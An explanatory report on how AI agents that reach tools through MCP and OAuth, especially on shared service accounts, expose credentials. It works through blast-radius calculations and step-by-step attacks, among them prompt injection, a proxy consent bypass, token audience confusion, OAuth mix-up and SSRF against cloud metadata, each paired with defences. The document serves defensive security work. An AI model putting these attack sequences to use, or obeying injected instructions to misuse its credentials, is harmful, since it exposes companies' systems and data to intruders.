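# Trust and credential risks when AI agents connect to many tools through shared service accounts

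## Agents, tools, tokens and service accounts

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. The model only produces text. A surrounding program reads that text, runs any tool it names, such as a ticket search or a database query, and returns the result to the model. To access ticket systems and databases, the agent needs credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that prove it has permission. Companies have long used service accounts, which belong to software rather than a person, for this purpose, and many now let several agents share one. An outsider who steals that account's credential or manipulates one of the agents may then gain access to everything the account can access.

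Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that dates from November 2024. A tool server is a program that lets an agent act on another system. The number of these tools has grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

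The examples that follow use a fictitious company with five agents, one each for support, sales, coding, finance and operations. It has eight tools: tickets, customer records, email, a code host, payments, files, a database and a cloud console, which is the control panel for the company's rented servers. Each agent needs three permissions to do its job.

| Agent | Permissions it needs |
|---|---|
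| Support | read tickets, write tickets, read customer records |
| Sales | read customer records, write customer records, send email |
| Coding | read code, write code, read tickets |
| Finance | read payments, read files, send email |
| Operations | read the cloud console, write to the cloud console, read the database |

No agent in the table needs more than three of the eight tools, and none needs to move money, since the finance agent only reads payments.

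### One request from end to end

Suppose an employee asks the support agent which of a customer's tickets are still open. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, describes such a request as a loop. The agent sends the model the question and descriptions of the available tools, the model picks a tool, and the agent calls it and adds the result to what the model sees. This repeats until the task is finished. Credentials are involved at four points.

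1. The employee signs in to the agent's application, as to any other program at work. The agent now knows who is asking.
2. The agent calls the language model. If an outside company hosts the model, the agent presents a key to that company. The model replies with a choice of tool, here a ticket search with the customer's name.
3. The agent sends the search to the tool server and attaches an access token, a string that stands for a limited permission. Under MCP the token travels in the header of every web request, and never in the address.
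4. The tool server calls the ticket system behind it, and for this it presents a different credential.

The tickets then come back by the same route, and the agent writes its answer.

The program around the model holds these credentials, and the model itself has none. Kasselman and colleagues say the model must not have any, because an attacker could hide instructions in text the model reads (prompt injection) and so get it to use or disclose the credentials. Keeping them in the program gives some protection against leaks but none against misuse, because the program attaches the token to whatever call the model chooses.

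The ticket system receives only the credential that the tool server presents, not the employee's sign-in or the agent's token. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* forbid the tool server to pass on the token it received from the agent and require it to use a separate one from the authorization server of the service it calls. According to Logto's *How an MCP server calls your API on behalf of users*, many early tool servers forwarded the agent's token. Logto, which sells login software, considered doing the same in its own tool server but decided against it because a token valid for the business system itself would have left no boundary between the tool server's permissions and the system's.

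The rule against forwarding tokens allows the second token to represent either the employee or the tool server. If it represents the tool server, it looks the same no matter who made the request.

### OAuth's four roles and a sample token

MCP takes this vocabulary from OAuth, the usual standard for giving one program limited access to data held by another. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problem OAuth solves with the example of a printing service that needs someone's photos from a photo site. Before OAuth, the service had to ask for that person's password, which gave it far more access than it needed. The owner could shut out one such service only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too, and a break-in at any of them exposed everything behind the password. OAuth instead gives the printing service its own credential with narrower permissions.

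The standard defines four roles. The resource owner is whoever can grant access, usually a person. The client is the program that wants access. The resource server holds the data or performs the action. The authorization server checks the owner's identity, asks for approval where necessary, and issues the tokens. In the example, the employee is the resource owner, the support agent is the client, the tool server is the resource server, and the company's login service is the authorization server. When the tool server calls the ticket system, it acts as a client itself.

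Under MCP, the agent first calls the tool server without a token. The server rejects the call and points the agent to its authorization server. The agent opens the authorization server's page in a browser, where the employee signs in and approves access. The browser then returns a one-time code to the agent, which exchanges it for an access token and repeats the original call with that token. The full specification is much longer than this summary because attackers have found ways to interfere with nearly every step.

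OAuth leaves the format of the token open. It can be a random string that the receiving server looks up, or it can be a signed document that carries its own information. Bertocci (2021), in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, standardized the second form. A token for the support agent on that pattern, with invented values, has these fields:

| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
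|---|---|---|
| iss | the company's login service | issuer: the authorization server that made the token |
| sub | employee 417 | subject: the person for whom the client acts |
| client_id | support-agent | the program that obtained the token |
| aud | the ticket tool server | audience: the only place where the token should work |
| scope | tickets:read tickets:write | the actions that the token permits |
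| iat | 1 December 2026, 09:00 | time of issue |
| exp | 1 December 2026, 10:00 | expiry |
| jti | a long unique string | serial number |

The receiving server has to check the token's signature, issuer, audience and expiry, allowing a few minutes on the expiry for differences between clocks, and it must refuse a token that fails any of these checks. Audience, which limits where a token works, is easily confused with scope, which limits what the token can do there. Every scope in a token has to make sense for its audience, so if customer records are behind their own tool server, the support agent needs a second token for its third permission.

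OAuth scopes give only coarse control over what an agent can do. OAuth doesn't define any specific scopes; each authorization server defines its own, and the resource server has to enforce them. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a scope such as permission to send email cannot specify the recipient, the content or the current task. MCP also lets scopes accumulate. When a token lacks a required scope, the tool server returns the name of the missing scope, and the agent requests a new token with that scope added to the ones it already had. If the tool server gives no guidance at the start, the agent requests every scope in the server's published list. That list is meant to be minimal under the specification, but nothing in the exchange enforces this.

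*The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) recommends short-lived access tokens so that a leaked one does limited damage. OAuth 2.1 consolidates the older standard and its later corrections. It was still a draft in September 2026, although MCP already builds on it. The authorization server sets the actual lifetime. The sample token in Bertocci (2021) expires 245 days after issue, but its values were presumably not meant as a recommendation.

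A refresh token lets the agent get new access tokens when the old ones expire, without the employee having to approve the agent again. It is a separate, usually longer-lived credential that the client presents only to the authorization server. The authorization server does not have to issue one, but if it does, a thief who steals it may be able to keep getting new access tokens long after the first has expired.

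Most access tokens are also bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. The ticket tool server can verify that the token in the table is genuine and current, but it cannot verify from the token alone that the support agent sent it. Hardt and colleagues recommend but do not require sender-constrained tokens, which work only with a secret key held by the rightful user.

### Three ways to supply the credential

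In the sample token the subject is a person. It need not be, and the choice of subject separates the arrangements that developers use.

Delegation by each user is the arrangement closest to OAuth's original purpose. Each employee approves the support agent in a browser, and the agent works with that employee's tokens. If the tool server also obtains its second token in the employee's name, the ticket system can limit the agent to what the employee may see, and its log will record that employee's name. A Model Context Protocol tutorial strongly recommends authorization when a tool server handles someone's email or documents, when the company must audit who did what, or when the service requires the user's consent. Developers choose delegation for those reasons, but it takes more work to set up, since each service needs an authorization server and each employee has to go through the approval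 screens. It also works poorly for an agent that runs on a timer overnight, when nobody is available to approve its access.

A shared service account removes the approval screens. OAuth supports this through the client credentials grant, in which the client identifies itself to the authorization server and receives a token under permissions that an administrator arranged beforehand. No resource owner takes part. According to Bertocci, the token's subject field should then identify the client application. If all five agents use one registration, their tokens carry the same subject and client identifier, so a service cannot use those fields to distinguish the finance agent's requests from the coding agent's.

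Often the connection doesn't use OAuth, only a static API key, a long string that the service accepts until somebody cancels it. Sometimes the developer has no better option. *Securing MCP Servers and MCP Apps with Pomerium*, a course for programmers from iximiuz Labs, describes a tool server that uses one fixed credential for every caller because the outside service doesn't offer OAuth. Where the service does offer it, the course calls OAuth strictly better. A single key is also less work to manage than several. Kasselman and colleagues nonetheless call static keys an antipattern for agents, because such keys convey no identity, tend to live long and are hard to replace. The practice is still widespread. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites second-hand figures that 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys, while 21.9% treat agents as separate identities.

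Developers use service accounts for agents out of habit, and the habit was fairly reasonable for older software. Surapani and colleagues note that a conventional service account runs a stable program against resources fixed in advance, whereas an agent chooses its tools as it runs, partly based on what it has just read. An administrator who gives a nightly backup job access to the database knows what the job will do with it, but one who gives the operations agent the same access knows only the agent's purpose.

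The remaining arrangement puts an integration platform, or gateway, between the agents and the services. *Per-user OAuth to upstream MCP servers*, by the gateway vendor Zuplo, describes how the gateway registers as an OAuth client with each service, sends each user through that service's approval screen, and stores the resulting tokens in encrypted form. The agent calls the gateway with a token that works only there. Zuplo's *Authentication overview* explains that the gateway then looks up the user's stored credential, renews it if necessary and adds it to the outgoing request. Developers like this because somebody else does the OAuth work. In the set-up that iximiuz Labs teaches, the tool's code just reads a header, and the agent never sees the service's token. Unlike a shared account, this arrangement keeps each user's permissions separate. But all the tokens are in one store, and when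 a vendor runs the platform for many customers, that store holds credentials to the systems of unrelated companies.

MCP does not require developers to adopt any of these, because its specification makes authorization optional. For tool servers that agents reach over the web, the specification recommends the OAuth procedure with the word "should", which in standards language allows exceptions for good reason. For tool servers that run on the same machine as the agent and exchange messages with it directly, it advises against the procedure and instead has them take credentials from their environment, meaning the settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. The tutorial explains that a local program has many ways to obtain a user's credentials and that the OAuth procedure was designed for remote servers.

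Taking the key from the environment is sensible for a programmer who wants an agent to read files on a laptop, but it means that MCP's rules on audience and scope do not govern that key. The key may be a narrow token that expires within an hour or the administrator's two-year-old master key, and the tool server will start with either. The quickest way for the company with five agents to get a working system is therefore to create one service account with every permission in the first table and copy its key into the settings of every tool server.

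## What one shared credential puts at risk

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states the principle of least privilege, which is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A shared service account breaks this principle. A program with few privileges does less damage when it goes wrong, and if somebody misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine. Saltzer and Schroeder meant the principle to protect against accidents and errors as much as attacks, so it suits agents, which can choose a harmful action without any outsider's help.

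### The reach of a credential

A credential's reach is the set of permissions it carries. In the company with five agents, a separate account for each agent would have a reach of three. The permissions table has fifteen entries, but reading tickets, reading customer records and sending email each appear twice, so a single account shared by all five agents needs twelve permissions. Each agent then has nine that its job does not require. For example, the support agent reads text that any customer can write, and its credential also lets it reconfigure the company's servers.

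Trimming the shared account's permissions does not help. Google Cloud's *Choose the best way to use and authenticate service accounts* explains that some applications may not work if the account has only the permissions they all need, while each application gets too much access if the account has every permission that any of them needs. Here no permission is common to all five agents, so the trimmed account would have none. The combined set of permissions also tends to grow. If the company added a sixth agent to issue refunds, the other five would also be able to move money.

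*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) attributes excessive permissions to developers anticipating future needs, the complexity of managing credentials, and underestimates of the possible damage. It gives the example of a calendar tool with administrator access to a company's whole Google Workspace, through which an injected instruction could reach email and files. Credentials can also be shared by default. When a developer creates a virtual machine on Google Cloud without naming a service account, the machine can run under a default account, which may have permission to read and modify everything in the project.

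Blast radius means everything an intruder can reach with one stolen credential or one compromised component. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) includes an agent's credentials, file permissions, network routes, tools, and the services that will act on its behalf. It also discusses a database incident in which one identity could reach both the live data and the recovery copies. Adding a warning to the agent's instructions does not reduce this access.

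The agent's list of tools limits the damage from some attacks. If the support agent can call only the ticket and customer-record tools, an attacker who plants instructions in a ticket can do only what those tools allow, even though the key behind them has twelve permissions. An attacker who copies the key, or who finds a tool that runs arbitrary commands on the machine that holds it, gets all twelve.

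### Expected exposure

Suppose each agent has an illustrative 5% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others, and that the intruder can then use every permission the agent's credential grants. The chance that at least one of the five agents is compromised is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. With the shared account, any compromise exposes all twelve permissions, so the expected number exposed is 0.226 × 12, or about 2.7.

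With separate accounts, the expected exposure is the sum of each permission's chance of exposure. Nine permissions belong to one agent each and have a 5% chance, which adds 0.45. The other three belong to two agents each and have a chance of 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, which adds 0.29. The total is about 0.74, so sharing multiplies the expected exposure by 3.7. The 5% figure has only a modest effect on this ratio, which is 3.9 if the yearly chance is 1% and 2.8 if it is 20%.

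A shared account gives every agent all the permissions that any of them needs, so an intruder who compromises one agent gets them all. Only the operations agent needs to write to the cloud console. If each of the five agents has a 5% chance of being compromised, an intruder has a 5% chance of getting that permission with separate accounts and a 22.6% chance with a shared one. The gap is wider if the support agent is more exposed than the others because it reads text written by strangers. If its chance of compromise is 15% and each of the others' is 2.5%, the intruder's chance of getting the permission is 2.5% with separate accounts and 23% with a shared one.

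Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, apply the same form of calculation to whole networks of services. They weight each service by the harm its loss would do, multiply that weight by the chance that at least one compromise reaches the service, and add up the results. The weights correct for the count above, which treats reading a ticket as equal to rewriting the cloud console. They also use a simpler score, which multiplies the chance of each compromise by the harm it would do and adds the products, even when those compromises would reach the same services. For the five agents, that score is 3.0 with the shared account and 0.75 with separate ones. It never understates the expected harm, but it can greatly overstate it when compromises tend to happen together.

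Five agents that run on the same model, framework and server share the same flaws, so one attack can compromise all of them. The table keeps each agent's yearly chance of being compromised at 5% and changes only how much of it comes from an event that hits all five at once. In the middle row, that event has a 2.5% chance, and each agent also has a separate chance of about 2.6% of being compromised on its own.

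| How compromises occur | Chance that at least one agent falls | Expected exposure, shared account | Expected exposure, separate accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 22.6% | 2.71 | 0.74 |
| Half from a common event | 14.4% | 1.73 | 0.67 |
| Always all together | 5% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Separate accounts offer less advantage as compromises become more correlated, and none in the last row. The average also doesn't show the worst case, which is losing all twelve permissions in a year. With separate accounts, the chance of that is about one in three million if compromises are independent, because all five agents would have to be compromised. If the agents are always compromised together, the chance is 5% with either separate or shared accounts. Separate accounts therefore help most when the agents differ in more than their credentials.

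### Attribution, borrowed rights, revocation and rotation

Sharing also makes an intrusion harder to investigate and stop. Google Cloud warns that its audit logs include the name of the service account but not of the application that used it. If someone exported the customer records through the shared account, investigators would have to examine all five agents and also consider an outsider with a copy of the key. With separate accounts, they would have the name of one agent. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and hence "the unit of accountability". They call a principal that several individuals may use a protection group. A shared service account is a protection group made up of programs, so its name in a log doesn't show which program acted.

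The company can recover some of the lost information by keeping its own records. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) recommends that the agent's application and the tool server both log the prompt, the tool the model chose and the parameters it used. Investigators could often match these entries to the service's log by time, but not if a thief used the key from another machine or an intruder could alter the records.

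Even an accurate audit log can make an attack hard to detect. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, alters contracts and approves payments. Detection is delayed because a trusted agent carried out every action, so the log looks legitimate. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) finds over-broad scope and missing attribution among the failures behind five documented incidents involving coding agents or developer credentials. The incidents were chosen to illustrate different mechanisms, so they don't show how common each failure is.

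Employees can also use an agent to get access they don't have themselves. A program that someone induces to use its legitimate power on behalf of a person who lacks that power is called a confused deputy, and an agent on a service account can easily become one. In a scenario from *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026), a developer with no access to a code repository asks the company's agent to fetch the code, and the agent does so under its own credentials. No system has a technical flaw. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a governance professional in healthcare describes the same problem, in which a colleague with access to patient data sets up an agent and lets others use it, giving them the patient data as well.

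Separate accounts reduce this problem but don't end it. An employee with no right to see customer records could still get them through a support agent with its own narrow account, unless the tool server checks the employee's rights. With the shared account, the employee might get anything that the twelve permissions allow and the agent's tools can reach. Some organizations deliberately let people borrow a service account's permissions. Google Cloud compares this to the commands that let a computer's user act briefly as its administrator, and advises against it unless people need the temporary increase in permissions.

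The usual response to a suspected theft is to revoke the credential, but revoking a shared one stops all five agents. If the coding agent begins to behave oddly after reading a ticket, the administrator can cancel the key, which also halts the finance and support agents, or leave it working while someone investigates. The administrator will be tempted to wait, and the intruder keeps all twelve permissions in the meantime. Agents also create more reasons to revoke a credential than ordinary software does. Besides leaked credentials, Surapani and colleagues list the end of a task, a changed prompt or model, corrupted memory, unusual patterns of calls and a detected injection. A company that revoked the shared credential for each of these reasons would interrupt every agent whenever one was affected.

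Sharing a key also makes it harder to rotate, or routinely replace. According to Google Cloud, the administrator creates a new key, switches the applications to it, disables the old one, and deletes the old one once it is clear that nothing needs it. Both keys work during the switch, so a careful rotation need not interrupt anything. But if the company has copied the old key into the settings of eight tool servers, somebody has to find every copy, and an agent that relies on a missed copy will break when the old key stops working. An administrator who has been through this has good reason to put off the next rotation, which gives anyone holding a leaked key longer to use it.

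### When sharing is reasonable

The simplest argument for sharing credentials is that it leaves fewer secrets to manage. If each of the eight services keeps its own accounts, sharing requires eight keys, while giving each agent its own requires eleven, because tickets, customer records and email each serve two agents. Three extra keys add little work, but fifty agents that each used three of the services would need 150 keys, each with an owner and a replacement date. Large companies already manage many non-human identities. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis that found 144 for every human identity.

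Sometimes agents have to share a credential because the service issues only one key per customer or charges for each account. Some Google interfaces do not support service accounts from outside Google Cloud. Google Cloud describes a workaround called domain-wide delegation, which lets one service account act as any user in the organization, including its most powerful administrators. An administrator can limit the types of data the account can access, but not which users it can impersonate. Google recommends avoiding this method when a service account can do the job directly or users can consent through OAuth.

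Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy governance pushes teams to build agents outside the company's oversight, often on shared or personal credentials that no inventory lists. If a separate account takes three weeks to approve and the shared key is in a settings file, some developers will copy the key. They propose making registration so easy that developers prefer the approved route. Sharing a credential also spares developers the work of finding out what access each agent needs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an account of a year of internal deployments in which overly narrow permissions left agents reasoning from incomplete information, while broad ones let small mistakes have large consequences. That is a reason to choose each agent's permissions carefully, and a separate account can be as broad as its agent's work requires.

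Sharing adds nothing to the expected exposure when all the agents need the same permissions. Suppose the company ran five copies of the support agent. One shared account would have a reach of three, and so would each of five separate accounts, so the expected exposure would be 0.68 either way. With a shared account, the company still couldn't tell which copy took an action or cut off just one copy, but it may reasonably accept that if the copies do the same work for the same team. The vendor hoop.dev is stricter, and considers a shared service account defensible when exactly one workload uses it, the scope is tight, and the owner accepts that actions can be traced only to the account. By that rule, no two of the company's five agents should share an account.

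### Separate accounts in one store

Suppose the company creates five separate accounts but keeps all five keys in one place, such as a settings file, a password vault or an integration platform. An intruder who takes over one agent gets only three permissions if that agent cannot read the other agents' keys. On a single machine, the agent often can read them, because a local tool server commonly runs with the same user privileges as the program that started it, as the Coalition for Secure AI points out. An intruder who breaks into the key store gets all twelve permissions, just as with the shared account.

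If the credential store also has a 5% chance of being stolen each year, independent of the agents, the expected exposure is 1.31 with separate accounts and 3.18 with the shared one. Separate accounts still remove more than half of the exposure, and they still allow attribution and individual revocation. But the store now accounts for nearly half of what remains, and narrowing the agents' permissions further reduces that part only if some permissions are dropped altogether.

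Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* describes how attackers in March 2026 compromised LiteLLM, a gateway that companies use to route requests to language models and that holds keys for many AI services. The attackers collected cloud credentials, database passwords and model keys, affecting an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. Even if each key in such a store has properly narrow permissions, an attacker who takes the whole store gets the access of all of them combined. Hartman is promoting a design for a credential broker, but this argument does not depend on that design.

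A broker that issues short-lived credentials on request leaves less to steal from the agents, though some component must still have the power to issue them. In the version that Google Cloud recommends for applications with several parts, a supervisor account can obtain tokens for all the other accounts, so it can still reach everything they can. The company can also divide the power to issue credentials. Taipale and Lainio model groups of services with independent issuers, so that the theft of one issuer's key exposes only its own group, though calls between groups take longer. In a replay based on traces of service calls, they divided the services into as many as six groups. Mean expected harm fell by up to 36% compared with a single group, within the limit they set on added delay. The replay used invented risk figures and treated compromises as independent.

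The division fails where services in different groups accept tokens from the same issuer, such as the company's login service. Whoever controls the login service can make a valid token for any agent at every service that trusts it, no matter where the company keeps the agents' keys.

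## How trust between services can be abused

An intruder can abuse the trust that other programs place in a login service without controlling that service. It is easier to exploit implicit trust, where a program accepts a request because of where it comes from or which credential it carries, without checking who asked and for what. Programmers knew about this weakness long before AI agents existed.

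### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts a "nearly true" incident from the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users ran a compiler and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write any file there, including the company's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

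It is hard to say which part was at fault. The compiler could have refused to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have refused to write to the billing file by name, but then somebody would have had to change the compiler whenever its directory gained another sensitive file. Hardy points out that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the compiler received its licence. The compiler then had authority from both the user and the licence, and no way to specify which one to use for a particular file.

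Tymshare repaired the flaw by adding a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. Some applications soon needed more than two, and the rules for opening a file eventually contained fourteen logical operators. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and carry permission to use it. Under that design, the user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file has no capability for that file to give. Hardy worked for a company that built an operating system on this principle, so the paper is partly an argument for its product, but his explanation of the problem holds whether or not capabilities are the best solution.

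A tool server with a service account is in the same position as the Tymshare compiler, because the system behind it checks only the server's account. OAuth does not remove the problem, because an access token, unlike a capability, permits a class of actions without identifying the particular ticket or file. The agent names that separately in the call's parameters, as Tymshare's user typed a file name, and it may take those parameters from text that a stranger wrote.

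### A consent page that never appears

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a version of the confused deputy that arises in a proxy, meaning here a tool server that connects agents to an outside service and acts as a single OAuth client of that service. The attack needs four conditions together:

- The proxy uses one fixed client ID at the outside service, often because that service does not let new clients register automatically.
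- The proxy itself lets any client register, and gives each one its own client ID.
- After a user's first approval, the outside service leaves a cookie in the browser and does not ask again about the same client ID.
- The proxy does not ask the user to approve each new client before it sends the browser on to the outside service.

Each of these is a reasonable choice by itself. Suppose the company's coding agent reaches the code host through such a proxy.

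1. An employee connects the coding agent. The code host asks whether the proxy may have access, the employee agrees, and the code host sets its cookie.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives a return address on the attacker's own server.
3. The attacker sends the employee a link that starts an authorization request for the new client.
4. The employee clicks it, and the browser arrives at the code host with a request under the proxy's usual client ID.
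5. The code host finds the cookie, skips its consent page and returns a one-time code to the proxy.
6. The proxy exchanges that code for a token to the employee's repositories. It then creates a one-time code of its own for the new client and sends the browser, with this code, to the attacker's address.
7. The attacker exchanges the proxy's code for an access token and can use the code host through the proxy as if they were the employee.

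The employee has only clicked a link. Both services' checks gave the correct result, since the client was registered, the return address matched the registration, and the employee had approved the proxy. But the code host's cookie records consent to the proxy, which serves many clients, and one of them now belongs to the attacker.

PKCE (proof key for code exchange), OAuth's usual protection for one-time codes, does not stop the proxy attack. Under PKCE, a client creates a secret when it starts a request and reveals it when it redeems the code, so someone who only intercepts the code cannot use it. In the proxy attack, the attacker started the request and therefore knows the secret.

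Removing any one of the four conditions would stop the attack, but the proxy's operator has little choice about which one to remove. The code host decides how its cookie works and whether clients can register there. Closing the proxy's own registration would shut out agents from developers the operator doesn't know, which are the agents MCP is meant to connect. The remaining option is to ask the user for consent. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a proxy with a fixed client ID to get the user's consent for each dynamically registered client before forwarding the request.

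The proxy keeps a list of the clients each user has approved and checks it before contacting the outside service. If a client is not on the list, the proxy shows its own consent page with the client's name, the permissions it would get at the outside service and the return address. The return address must match the registered one character for character. A proxy normally stores a random value in the browser before sending the browser to the outside service, and checks the value when the browser returns. It must store that value only after the user has approved the page, because otherwise an attacker could craft a request that bypasses the page.

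This remedy depends on the employee reading the page. An attacker can register a client under the name "Coding Agent", leaving the return address as the only sign of the deception. The rule as worded also covers only clients that register dynamically, but a proxy may accept clients that identify themselves in newer ways. The list of approved clients in the Model Context Protocol guide is safer in this respect because it applies to any client ID.

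When a proxy reaches the outside service through a shared service account, the outside service doesn't show users a consent page. Anyone who obtains a token from the proxy can do whatever both the account's permissions and the proxy's tools allow, without needing the cookie or the link. Protection therefore depends entirely on how the proxy decides who gets a token.

### One token at two services

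A tool server that trusts a token's issuer may not check whether the token was issued for that server. Suppose the company's login service issues tokens without an audience, and the support agent presents one to the ticket tool server, which an intruder has taken over. The intruder copies the token and presents it to the customer-record server. That server accepts it because the signature is genuine, the issuer is the company's own login service, the token has not expired and the subject is employee 417. Scope would prevent this if the customer-record server checked it and the token listed only ticket permissions, but not if both servers call their scope "read".

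Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, calls this audience confusion and argues that it results from failing to bind a token to its intended audience. Preventing it requires action by three programs. The agent names the intended tool server in a field called the resource indicator, both when it asks for authorization and when it collects the token. The authorization server writes that name into the token as its audience. The tool server then rejects any token that does not name it. The intruder's copy then works only at the ticket server, which the intruder already controls.

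The weak point is the authorization server, which MCP has the least influence over. An agent must send the resource indicator even if the authorization server doesn't support it, but the protection works only if it does. If the company's authorization server ignores the field, its tokens will have no audience or the wrong one, and the tool server has to reject them all or find other proof that it is the intended recipient. A developer under deadline may drop the audience check instead, and the system will still appear to work.

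A token's audience is also only as narrow as the address it contains. Under MCP, agents should give the most specific address they can. If the company ran all eight tool servers under one host name and the agents named only the host, a token for reading tickets would pass the payments server's audience check.

Token passthrough goes a step further. A tool server accepts a token that the issuer did not make for it, and forwards the token unchanged to the service behind it. The Model Context Protocol guide lists several consequences:

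- An agent that holds a token valid at the ticket system can call that system directly and avoid the tool server's rate limits, validation and monitoring.
- The tool server may be unable to read the token, and then it cannot tell one agent from another.
- The ticket system's log may name a source other than the tool server that actually sent the request.
- A thief with a stolen token can use the tool server as a relay for taking data out.

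Because of these risks, a tool server must use a separate token for the service behind it. Agents must also send a tool server only tokens issued by that server's authorization server.

Passthrough is simple to build and carries the employee's identity all the way to the ticket system. For developers whose tool server is only a relay, the guide argues that the server may need its own controls later, and that adding them will be easier if its tokens have been separate from the start. This is sensible but not very strong. The risk of replay is a better argument against passthrough, because every server on the path holds a credential that works at the next one.

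A developer who replaces the employee's token with a shared service account still follows the rule, because the separate token may represent the tool server. Like Hardy's compiler, the tool server then takes requests under one authority and carries them out under another. To avoid this, the tool server must check the employee's rights itself or obtain the separate token in the employee's name, which OAuth supports through token exchange.

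Attackers can also exploit the way a tool server keeps data between calls. MCP has had no sessions of its own since July 2026, so a tool server that needs to remember a half-finished workflow gives the agent a handle, a string that the agent sends back as an ordinary parameter. Servers must not treat the handle as proof of identity, because anyone who obtained or guessed it could then act on another user's workflow. The guide advises servers to store each handle with the user named in the verified token. With a shared service account, the five agents' tokens all name the same subject, so this precaution would not stop the support agent from using a handle that belongs to finance.

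### False authorization servers

Under MCP, the tool server tells the agent which authorization server to use, so a hostile tool server can send the agent to one that the attacker runs. The agent first fetches a metadata document, which lists the authorization server's name (its issuer) and the addresses for signing in and collecting tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the issuer in the document to be identical to the issuer the agent used to work out the document's address. If a document fetched from the attacker's address lists the company's login service as its issuer, the agent must discard it.

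This check does not stop an attacker who runs an authorization server under its own name. An agent may use many authorization servers, and an attacker who controls one can try a mix-up attack. The agent starts a sign-in with the attacker's server, which redirects the browser to the company's genuine login service. The employee signs in and approves as usual, and the login service returns a one-time code to the agent. The agent still treats the sign-in as one with the attacker's server, so it sends the code there to redeem it.

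PKCE doesn't stop this attack, because the agent sends its secret to the attacker along with the code. Resource indicators don't stop it either if the attacker's server alters the request on its way to the honest one. To prevent the attack, the honest server puts its own name in the response that carries the code. The agent records the expected issuer before it opens the browser, compares the two names when the response arrives, and stops if they differ. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* requires an exact match, so even a trailing slash counts as a difference, and it applies the same check to error messages.

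Agents must make this comparison whenever a name is present, but authorization servers are only advised to include one. If a server announces in its metadata that it sends its name and a response lacks it, the agent rejects the response. If the server neither announces nor sends its name, the agent proceeds without protection. MCP's maintainers expect a later version to require the name.

Sometimes an attacker wants the agent's own credentials more than the employee's authorization code. Many agents have a client ID and secret that they present to the authorization server, and an agent on a service account may need nothing else to get a token. If the agent stored the secret under the tool server's name, a malicious tool server could announce a new authorization server, and the agent would send the secret there. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* for July 2026 requires agents to store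 these credentials under the issuer that gave them, never present them to another issuer, and register again when the authorization server changes. When several agents share one client registration, this rule protects the secret they all use.

Attackers can also impersonate the agent. In the newer registration method, an agent's client ID is a web address where its maker publishes a document listing the agent's name and return addresses. This proves that the maker controls the domain. But programs on a laptop usually receive their one-time codes at a local address, and the document cannot prove which program is listening there. An attacker who can run a program on the employee's machine can present the genuine agent's client ID, listen on a local port and collect the code once the employee approves the request. The consent page shows the genuine agent's name. MCP requires the authorization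 server to display where the code will go and recommends an extra warning for local addresses, but the employee still has to notice the attack.

### Hostile addresses in the metadata

Before an agent signs in to a new tool server, it fetches several web addresses that the server chose. When the server rejects the agent's first request, its response can include the address of its metadata. That metadata lists authorization servers, and their metadata lists further addresses. In an attack called server-side request forgery, a hostile server can set any of these to an address inside the company's network. The agent runs behind the firewall, so its request gets through where the attacker's would not.

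The most valuable target is the cloud provider's metadata service, which runs at a fixed internal address and gives programs on a rented machine the credentials of that machine's service account. The hostile tool server names that address as the location of its own metadata. The agent fetches it, receives the credentials, and may disclose them in its next request or error message. If the machine runs under the company's shared account, the attacker gets twelve permissions even though the agent only tried to connect. Other addresses lead to administration pages or databases on the same machine, and some requests change data there.

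The Model Context Protocol guide recommends that agents fetch such addresses only over encrypted connections, refuse private address ranges, and check every redirect the same way. It advises developers against writing their own address filters, because attackers can encode one address in several ways and home-made filters tend to miss some. An attacker's domain may also resolve to a harmless address when the agent checks it and to an internal one a moment later, so the guide suggests routing these requests through an outgoing proxy that blocks internal destinations. Nearly all of this is advice, and the only firm requirement, for agents that run on servers, is to consider the risk and adopt suitable protections.

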